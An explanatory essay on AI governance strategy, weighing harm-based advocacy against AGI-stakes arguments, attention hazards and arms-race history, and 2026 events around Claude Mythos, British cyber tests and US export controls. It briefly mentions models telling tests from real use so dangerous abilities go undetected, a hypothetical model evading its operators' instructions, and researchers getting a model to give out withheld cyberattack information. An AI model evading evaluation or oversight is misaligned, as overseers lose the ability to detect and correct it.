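# Governing AI through concrete near-term risks instead of AGI stakes

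## What does it mean to govern AI through concrete harms?

Governing AI through concrete harms means arguing for AI laws, standards and company rules by pointing to dangers such as bioweapons, cyberattacks, fraud and harm to children, while saying little about artificial general intelligence (AGI). This harm-based case differs from the AGI-stakes case, which rests on what AGI or superintelligence could do to the balance of power, to safety or to human survival. Both cases can support the same bill. At a hearing on mandatory testing of AI models, for example, a witness making the harm-based case might warn that a chatbot could help an amateur grow a pathogen, while one making the AGI-stakes case might warn that a company could lose control of a system smarter than its engineers.

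### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. Some writers use a stricter definition of AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

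A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write code, summarise research and answer legal questions. Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. To measure it, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, assign both the same task and compare the results. A model that repeats what a person could find in a minute with a search engine provides almost no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

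Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think matter. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, but their evidence dates from before December 2025 and so doesn't cover the AI-agent incidents of 2026.

### Four harms

General-purpose models can explain how to handle dangerous pathogens and can troubleshoot failed laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It remains uncertain how much this raises the danger in practice, since an attacker still has to obtain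 materials and produce the agent.

Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyberattacks to find software flaws and write malicious code. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. It is hard to say whether AI has made attacks more frequent overall, because better detection would also increase the number recorded.

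Fraudsters clone voices and fake videos to impersonate executives or relatives, and some executives have authorised transfers of millions as a result. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Nobody has good totals for this kind of fraud, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions keep quiet.

People also use image generators to make sexual pictures of children, and schoolchildren have run photographs of classmates through "nudify" apps. A 2023 study found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. Labels and detectors, the usual remedies for fakes, do little to prevent this harm, because the pictures hurt people even when everyone knows they are fake.

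"Concrete" covers two kinds of risk. Fraud and abuse imagery already have victims. The bioweapons argument rests on laboratory tests and on reasoning about what somebody might do next, so it has more in common with the AGI-stakes case than the word "concrete" suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait for proof leave people exposed. Advocates who argue from fraud avoid much of this dilemma because the harm is already happening, but those who argue from engineered pandemics still face it.

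### Three claims to test

The strategy depends on three claims, and evidence can count against each of them.

The capacity claim is that a focus on concrete harms is enough to build regulatory capacity, meaning staff who can read a developer's test results, legal powers to demand those results, and a budget. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, are obvious places to look for support. One reason to doubt the claim is that many of the tools fraudsters and abusers use are free or cheap and need no technical skill, so a legislature could crack down on voice cloning and nudify apps without regulating the company that trains the most capable model.

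The discretion claim is that arguing from concrete harms does not advertise AI's strategic advantages. An official who hears that AGI could overpower every rival may decide that his own country should build it first. This is an attention hazard, a risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already known. Warnings about voice-clone fraud would not give him that idea. Warnings about cyberattacks might, because intelligence services can also use AI that finds software flaws. The claim fails if governments still learn about AI's strategic advantages from arguments about concrete harms.

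The transfer claim is that institutions built to address concrete harms can later govern far more capable systems. A body that already reviews tests for bioweapon uplift has technical staff and a reporting channel with developers, and could in principle add loss of control to the risks it reviews. But its mandate might limit its authority to weapons and casualties. Its methods might also stop working. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected.

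Some of the claims can be true while others are false. For example, a country could have a regulator that handles fraud and pathogens competently but has no idea what to do about an AI system that resists correction. How much that would disappoint an advocate depends on why they argued for regulating concrete harms.

### People who think present harms matter most

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, holds that governance should start from harms people already suffer. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that AGI receives outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing. They make three criticisms of the thinking behind that attention.

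One problem with governing AI around AGI stakes is technological determinism. Writers begin with some probability that AGI will arrive, then treat its arrival as a fixed constraint on policy, even though policy might promote or prevent it. Citizens lose the chance to ask which systems they want and who should build them.

Another problem is false precision. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the number of people it would affect. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of saving them counts as ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and the product outweighs any present concern. But researchers get numbers like that 1% by polling experts about something that has never happened, not by measuring how often it occurs, as they could with repeated coin tosses.

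Their remaining criticism is that focusing on extinction creates an illusion of neutrality. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a framework centred on it looks impartial, even though it leaves out dignity and rights because nobody can quantify them. Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies, since it threatens no current business model.

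These objections are strongest against arguments that depend on vast numbers of future people. Somebody who expects AGI within ten years and fears for people now living can leave out future generations, and the dispute is then about uncertain evidence, as it is when regulators face any new hazard. Loi and colleagues also offer a speculative causal chain of their own, in which human rights violations lead to democratic erosion and then to a society that cannot coordinate against existential threats. They argue that longtermists neglect such chains because the chains are harder to model, but grant that showing how common this neglect is would take empirical research.

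The harms AlgorithmWatch lists barely overlap with bioweapons and cyberattacks. Its staff study algorithmic discrimination, the conditions of workers who train AI and the spread of data centres into European communities. During regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, they found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. This programme depends only on the capacity claim, although Loi and colleagues hope that today's decisions will leave behind institutions able to face "whatever future arrives".

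In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology rather than a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. They use "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The blogger oliviahelens, who disagrees with them in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the prescription as resilience. On her summary, society should prepare to withstand catastrophic risks, because drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. This leaves room for ordinary regulation, and a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument against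 drastic measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prescription depends on a forecast, so it would lose much of its support if AI systems began to act like autonomous agents with their own aims. Loi and colleagues instead make an argument about whose injuries count, which faster technical progress would not refute.

### People who share the measure and not the reason

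In the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, the same blogger thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but disagrees with nearly all of the reasoning behind them. The blogger argues that because AI is not normal, the United States cannot safely slow its defences while adversaries speed up their offence.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that AI policy researchers make such arrangements on purpose. They saw a field that had split, at least in its own perception, into a near-term camp that worked on bias and surveillance and a long-term camp that worried about advanced AI, and they feared that policymakers who watched the two quarrel would treat both as interest groups. They cite three historical cases in support. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in 2003 and missed a chance to engage politicians. Biologists at Asilomar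 in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA work, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles kept a consensus on concrete goals that helped bring about the 1972 ABM Treaty. These selected cases cannot show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have contributed" to the nanotechnologists' failure.

Stix and Maas's remedy is the "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept they borrow from constitutional law. Judges on a panel can agree that a police search was unlawful without agreeing on why, with one reasoning from privacy and another from property. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They compare them to the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible doctrines converge on the same principles of justice.

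This kind of agreement suits disputes that are relatively hard to resolve, either because nobody can settle them soon or because the parties lack the time to reason them through. The parties must also share an urgent practical problem. They commit to a measure that each wants for its own reasons, without having to agree on those reasons. For example, one camp may want caution in publishing AI research that criminals could misuse because it fears fraud and misinformation, while another wants caution because it fears the open development of very advanced systems. Both can support the same publication norm. Stix and Maas expect this approach to work in three more areas: military uses of AI, disinformation, and the protection of citizens from opaque systems that steer their behaviour.

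Stix and Maas expect four benefits: less public confusion, a united body of experts for policymakers to consult, policies that apply across fields such as medicine and the military, and rules that last longer because they neither assume AI will advance nor become obsolete if it does. This is an early form of the transfer claim, which they assert without testing.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can fail. It can be brittle, because the parties never worked out where their alignment ends, so it may break when AI changes. Suppose both camps back a rule that developers must test for bioweapon uplift, and a model then passes the test but evades its operators' instructions. The rule doesn't cover this, and one camp may see no reason to extend it. An agreement is also a stopgap, and a hasty one can cut short the conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy.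 A sloppy one may settle on a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" when the parties needed a certification scheme with named tests. Stix and Maas call this last outcome the worst of both worlds, since it stifles debate and produces no policy. They also admit that their proposal assumes AI issues are urgent, which others might contest.

Loi and colleagues argue that near-term and long-term work could inform each other in theory but stay "structurally at odds" in practice, because "one framework is designed to override the other". This objection applies more to the division of money and attention than to any single rule. A rights campaigner and a longtermist can both support an audit requirement. But when a new agency has to decide how to spend its budget, the longtermist will always calculate that extinction comes first, and their agreement on audits gives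 them no way to settle that dispute.

### People who worry most about AGI and do not say so

Other advocates talk about fraud and pathogens in public but stay in the field because they fear AGI. Some who share that fear say so openly, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns in print that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats the institute's text as typical of people who warn of existential risk, and compares it with one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to accelerate, and one by a research institute that studies present harms. This method works for people who publish what they believe, but it would not distinguish an advocate who leaves out their main worry from someone who does not have it. Nobody can therefore tell from public texts how many advocates leave out their fear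 of AGI.

It is easy to see why these advocates stay silent about AGI. Legislators do not need child abuse imagery explained to them, fraud has documented victims, and neither gives a government a motive to race. Whether the silence is honest is a separate question. These advocates differ from the camps that Stix and Maas describe, whose disagreement is public. A partner in an incompletely theorized agreement knows that the other side has different reasons and can watch for the point where they diverge, but a silent advocate's partner does not know to watch for it.

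These advocates need all three claims to be true. If the transfer claim fails, a campaigner against deepfakes still has a regulator for deepfakes, but advocates who kept quiet about loss of control will have spent years on a regulator with no authority over it. Their silence also makes that failure more likely, because a legislator who has heard only about pathogens and voice clones has no reason to write loss of control into the regulator's mandate.

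## Can talk of AGI's stakes speed up a race?

The discretion claim rests on the worry that talk of AGI's power will make governments race to build it. A hurried programme leaves less time to make the system safe, so warning about AGI's dangers could make them more likely.

### Ideas that do harm when people notice them

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) has useful terms for the concern that talk of AGI's stakes could speed up a race. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. An idea hazard is an information hazard that comes from a general idea without a detailed plan. For example, a capable team that learns that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest alone.

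An idea hazard comes from telling people something new, while an attention hazard can come from getting them to take seriously an idea they could have read years ago. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary does not know which to pursue. If a country's defence experts talk constantly about viral attacks, they signal to the adversary that viruses deserve more study than conventional explosives. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

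AGI fits the definition of an attention hazard better than that of an idea hazard. Novelists had described thinking machines for decades, and some companies had openly made AGI their goal. Any minister could have read about it, but may not have thought of it as something to fund.

Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm. A government that hears about AGI may want safety, power or both, so a warning could also lead it to regulate. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An advocate who leaves AGI out of a speech isn't censoring anyone, but an official who learned that safety researchers were avoiding the subject on purpose might also infer that it is valuable.

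### Campos's argument for silence

In December 2022, less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Siméon Campos applied this worry to AGI in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022). He argued that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful. For example, an advocate who explains how people could lose control of an AI system has to describe a system that plans better than its operators, which a defence ministry might want. Campos thought that governments and militaries had a worrying record of not caring whether a powerful technology was dangerous, so publicity could bring them into the race sooner.

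When readers challenged him, he gave reasons to think governments had not yet noticed. He wrote that very few people at an AI industry summit two months earlier had heard of GPT-3, then one of the best-known language models among researchers. He guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than about $200 million, and that a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI and speed up its arrival considerably. If he was right about those sums, one government entering the race could matter more than all the companies already working on AGI.

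His advice applied only to the general public. He favoured warning machine-learning researchers, who care what their peers think and could slow down or switch to safety work. He doubted that the public could ever clearly understand the risk, since it had not done so with climate change, which is easier to explain.

Campos's post compares a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. He put 60% on the claim that avoiding publicity about AGI risk is more promising if AGI comes soon. This was the lowest figure he gave any strategy on his list, and 50% would have meant he had no opinion. The figure is not the probability that publicity does harm, and a person could agree with it and still think silence a mistake in both worlds. Misha Yagudin, a commenter, objected that a recommendation cannot be true or false, and that such a probability does not show how much better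 one choice is. Campos replied that vague probabilities at least told readers how confident he was.

He also limited this advice to the period when governments knew little about AGI. He thought that once they were discussing it, talking about accidents would probably be a good strategy.

Campos's silence about AGI was also part of a different plan from the harm-based case. He expected national policy to do little good before 2030, because he thought Washington would act on extinction-level risks only under strong public pressure, which would probably take more than seven years to build. He therefore preferred to work on the companies, and his plan lost little by giving up public pressure. Advocates of the harm-based case want laws, so they lose more if silence about AGI means voters never ask for laws that address it.

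### Imagined races

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives the most detailed historical evidence on how experts start races. The physicist Leó Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, fearing that Hitler would get a bomb first, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP. But Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of materials and labour. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

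Daniel Ellsberg, later famous as a whistleblower, made a similar mistake at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. By Ellsberg's account, nearly everyone at RAND was obsessed with deterring the surprise attack that this "missile gap" seemed to allow, and he worked seventy-hour weeks during his first summer there. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Belfield suggests that the false alarm brought forward the build-up of intercontinental missiles by about five years.

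Scientists' talk can help start a sprint, but the atomic bomb and the missile gap both differ from the case Campos feared. Szilárd and Einstein asked for a weapon because a rival might build it, whereas Campos worried about people who say a technology is too dangerous to build. Szilárd's earlier silence is a closer parallel, but it became moot when German scientists split a heavy atom. The missile gap came from secret estimates, so public silence would not have prevented it. Belfield thinks secrecy made things worse, because officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy and classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret.

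One case in the comments below Campos's essay does match his mechanism. According to a commenter, Japan began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of pathogens in war and calling for a ban, and the Japanese assumed that the West already had such weapons. The commenter cites no source, so this is weak evidence.

Other commenters objected that Belfield had picked cases that suited his point. He acknowledged errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to establish which error was more common. He also agreed that Szilárd's choice was arguably right given what he knew in 1939. Belfield concludes that experts should confirm that a rival is racing before they ask their own government to race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018),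 whom he cites, had already treated the rhetoric of an AI race as a risk separate from the race itself.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which is almost exactly what Campos had feared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the recommendation as a sign that the US government may want more control over AI as it sees the implications for national security.

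The recommendation does not show what persuaded the commissioners. By 2024 ChatGPT had been public for more than a year and prominent researchers had warned of human extinction, and either could have caught their attention. The recommendation is clearer evidence of how people respond to the idea of AGI, because the commissioners knew the term and recommended racing.

A government can also control an AGI project without committing to race to the end. As safeguards for such a project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding authority, emergency pauses and the option of abandoning the attempt if nobody can make AGI safe. A state that took her advice could enter the race and later leave it, but it is doubtful that officials who had entered to beat a rival would ever do so. In Belfield's account, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning that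 there was no German programme to deter.

The recommendation did not lead directly to such a programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project at the launch, ExecutiveGov reported. But the mission gives national laboratories supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research, and building AGI is not its stated purpose.

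### What else draws governments in

Some of Campos's critics thought he had the cause wrong. Karl von Wendt, a novelist about to publish a book on AGI risk, argued in the comments that progress in AI, rather than public discussion of the dangers, makes people want to build AGI. He thought it had been too late for secrecy since Arthur C. Clarke wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also thought silence did harm, because people who believe that AI is wonderful and that the leading nation wins will treat the engineers who advance it as heroes until they see the danger.

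Although Belfield wrote an essay on false races, he told Campos that governments would almost certainly notice a technology this important. He pointed to cyber weapons, a field that people in the 1990s and 2000s expected private firms to dominate. Firms did much of the work, but states came to fund and direct it and carried out the largest attacks.

Campos reasonably replied to von Wendt that policymakers had mostly ignored GPT-3 for two years, so progress alone had not been enough to get their attention. Officials seem to need both a capability and a reason to look at it. ChatGPT was harder to ignore than GPT-3 because anyone could use it, and later systems were even harder to ignore. As systems improve, warnings probably do less to draw governments' attention, though nobody in the exchange measured how much less.

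### Superintelligence as an official word

By 2026, Campos's condition no longer held in Washington. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 already aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power", as GovCIO Media reported in *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

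The Trump administration has begun to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the change to Trump's complaint in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial". On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that American documents would use the new term, and a week later he signed an order requiring the executive branch to use it. He has also said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

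In the order, as Business Today noted in *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, "Super Intelligence" means whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals people set. A spam filter would probably qualify. Scientists reserve the term for AI that outperforms people at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An official who writes "SI" in a memo may therefore have no view about machines smarter than people. The evidence that Washington thinks of AI as a source of national power comes from the dominance policy, which predates the new name.

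After a September meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said both leaders had accepted the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's state news agency kept using "AI" in its account of their November meeting in Shenzhen, which Rediff quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

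Before that meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is some restraint, though on a narrow matter. Governments that know about AI's power can evidently race and negotiate at the same time. The US placed new restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the summit, and China threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

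Trump's speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen shows that official talk still leaves out loss of control. He claimed that America led the world in superintelligence, called it almost entirely good with "some bad elements", and rejected any global regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Because he was already advertising the power himself, an advocate who talked to that audience about loss of control would mostly be telling them about the danger. This is the reverse of Campos's problem, in which nobody could explain the danger without revealing the power.

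His argument may still hold elsewhere. A middle-sized government that has bought chatbots for its tax office may not think of AGI as something it could pursue, and a vivid campaign could change that. The argument also doesn't fail just because AGI is already widely known. Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard concerns ideas that are already public, and more talk can still make them more salient. But an advocate's speech draws little extra attention to something that the American president promotes at summits.

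### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose an advocate makes the AGI-stakes case to 100 officials, some of whom have never thought of AGI as a source of national power. Of these unaware officials, 20% respond by pushing their government to race, and each subtracts 10 points. Another 10% push for restraint, and each adds 10 points. The rest do nothing. The average effect per unaware official is (0.10 × 10) − (0.20 × 10) = −1 point.

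The other officials already know that AI is powerful, and learn only about the danger. Suppose that 10% of them push for restraint and none races any harder. The average effect is 0.10 × 10 = +1 point. The total then depends on how many officials are unaware:

| Unaware officials | Effect on unaware | Effect on aware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −90 | +10 | −80 |
| 50 | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | +90 | +80 |

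With these inputs, the warning helps if fewer than half of officials are unaware, which is a numerical example of Campos's condition. The threshold falls if racing does much more harm than restraint does good. If each racing official does 30 points of harm, each unaware official contributes −5 points, and the warning helps only when fewer than about 17 in 100 are unaware.

The assumption about aware officials matters more. In the last row, where only 10 officials are unaware, the total would still be +8 if the warning made 8% of the aware officials race harder, each subtracting the original 10 points. At 9%, it would fall to −1. When most of the audience already knows about AI's power, the sign of the total depends on whether hearing about the danger makes aware officials more cautious or more determined to reach AGI first. Neither Campos nor his critics estimated that. If aware officials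 responded just as unaware ones do, the warning would do harm no matter how many already knew.

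## Do warnings about concrete harms also reveal AI's strategic value?

Advocates who warn about fraud or cyberattacks without mentioning AGI can still reveal AI's strategic value to governments. They do so when officials realise that their own government could use the same ability against a rival, or that a rival could use it first. How often this happens depends on the harm.

### Fraud and child safety

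A scammer who clones a relative's voice takes money from individuals, and a government has nothing to gain by copying him. AI-generated sexual images of children have no strategic use. A state can regulate both for years without coming to see AI as a source of power.

China is a rough test of this. Its policymakers concentrated on immediate risks such as deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of the newest models led them to see AI as a danger to national security, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told AFP that Beijing saw AI as something like electricity or the car. But the Chinese government also recognized AI's power, and it wants faster AI development to strengthen its economy and military, as Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears,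 China calls them ‘fearmongering’* describes. At most, the case shows that years of attention to deepfakes did not cause the alarm that hacking caused within months.

Fraud warnings reveal a little about AI's strategic value, because software that can imitate an executive can also imitate a minister. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September 2026 that hostile forces were using generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk. This was the first of six risks he listed, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). But propagandists forged recordings long before AI, and any government can already buy voice-cloning software, so a warning about voice cloning gives nobody a reason to build or seize a frontier model.

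### Biological weapons

States that wanted biological weapons built them without AI. Leitenberg (2009), in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, estimates that four or five countries, including the Soviet Union, South Africa and Iraq, had offensive programmes between the early 1970s and 1989. American officials at the time put the number as high as ten. A government with its own microbiologists and laboratories gains much less from a chatbot's advice than a group that has neither. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon thinks this holds even for AGI. He argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, and that the main threat is that individuals and small groups could acquire weapons of mass destruction.

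A defence ministry therefore learns from a warning about biological uplift mainly that somebody else might attack. The ministry may still respond in ways the advocate did not intend. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, the US government appropriated $64 billion for biological defence in less than a decade. Leitenberg argues that the government's response made biological weapons more likely to spread. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biological defence institute, and a larger defence programme gives more people the kind of access he had.

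Warnings can also reach terrorists. In one well-documented case, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, sent a message about biological weapons to its military chief, Muhammad Atef, on 15 April 1999. "We only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", he wrote, explaining that the enemy kept expressing concern about how easy they were to produce. Al-Qaeda began a small weapons programme the next month. Pita and Gunaratna (2009), in *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, quote the message and trace it to two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul from a seller who said they were stolen from Atef's office.

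Leitenberg concludes that overheated American talk of bioterrorism provoked the programme. The message supports only part of that. Osama bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated al-Qaeda's interest in them to the aftermath of 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Pita and Gunaratna report both Tenet's account and Zawahiri's, which are compatible. The Tokyo attack may have made al-Qaeda want some weapon of mass destruction, and American warnings may then have led it to choose germs. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri had in mind William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

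This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since biological weapons were no secret. The warnings also exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make. According to Leitenberg, al-Qaeda never obtained a dangerous strain, and allied troops overran its facilities in December 2001. Unlike Cohen, an advocate who warns about AI uplift claims that a new tool can supply some of the expertise al-Qaeda lacked. If that is true, a group that acted on the warning would have a better chance than Zawahiri did. The danger is real, but it does not count against the discretion claim, which is about governments that might race.

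### Mythos and the British tests

Cyberattacks are the hard case for the discretion claim. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it considered the model's ability to attack networks too dangerous. It gave about 40 organisations access, and those whose use is known mostly looked for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

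Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

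The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, and would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the Institute also cut its estimate of the doubling time for these abilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months the following February, then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. The Institute advised companies to improve their security, and these findings help them decide how urgently to do so. The findings also give any intelligence service a public ranking of which models attack networks best.

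### Washington bought and restricted

When Anthropic announced Mythos, the Pentagon was trying to cut the company out of its supply chain. It had demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Yet two sources told Axios that within two weeks of the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that collects foreign communications, was using Mythos.

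Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos. It could show the Energy and Treasury departments, which help protect the power grid and the financial system, where companies and local governments were vulnerable. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), an anonymous official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in its warnings about hacking. He said the company was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and that it was succeeding. He spoke for an administration that was feuding with Anthropic, so he had a motive to describe the warnings as marketing. But agencies were "clamoring" for access by the end of April, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

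Their interest soon went beyond defence. In May the Greek news site LiFO relayed a Politico report that the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, had formed a joint task force to study how frontier models could serve the full range of Pentagon missions, including on highly classified systems. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* recounts a June *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency. A person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and it is unclear whether anyone has used Mythos in a live attack.

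Meanwhile the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, as The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports. It was also exploring an order to bring Anthropic back into federal use, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's reply that compute was "not a constraint". If compute was the real worry, the refusal may also have protected the government's own supply, but the motive is unclear from the reports. By June Anthropic was expanding access to about 150 more organisations anyway.

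The harshest restriction came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5, a public model built on the newer Mythos 5, to give out information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Anthropic said it had no option but to switch both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first use of American export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. An official added that any later model above Mythos's capability level would have to go through the government before release. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes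 limits*).

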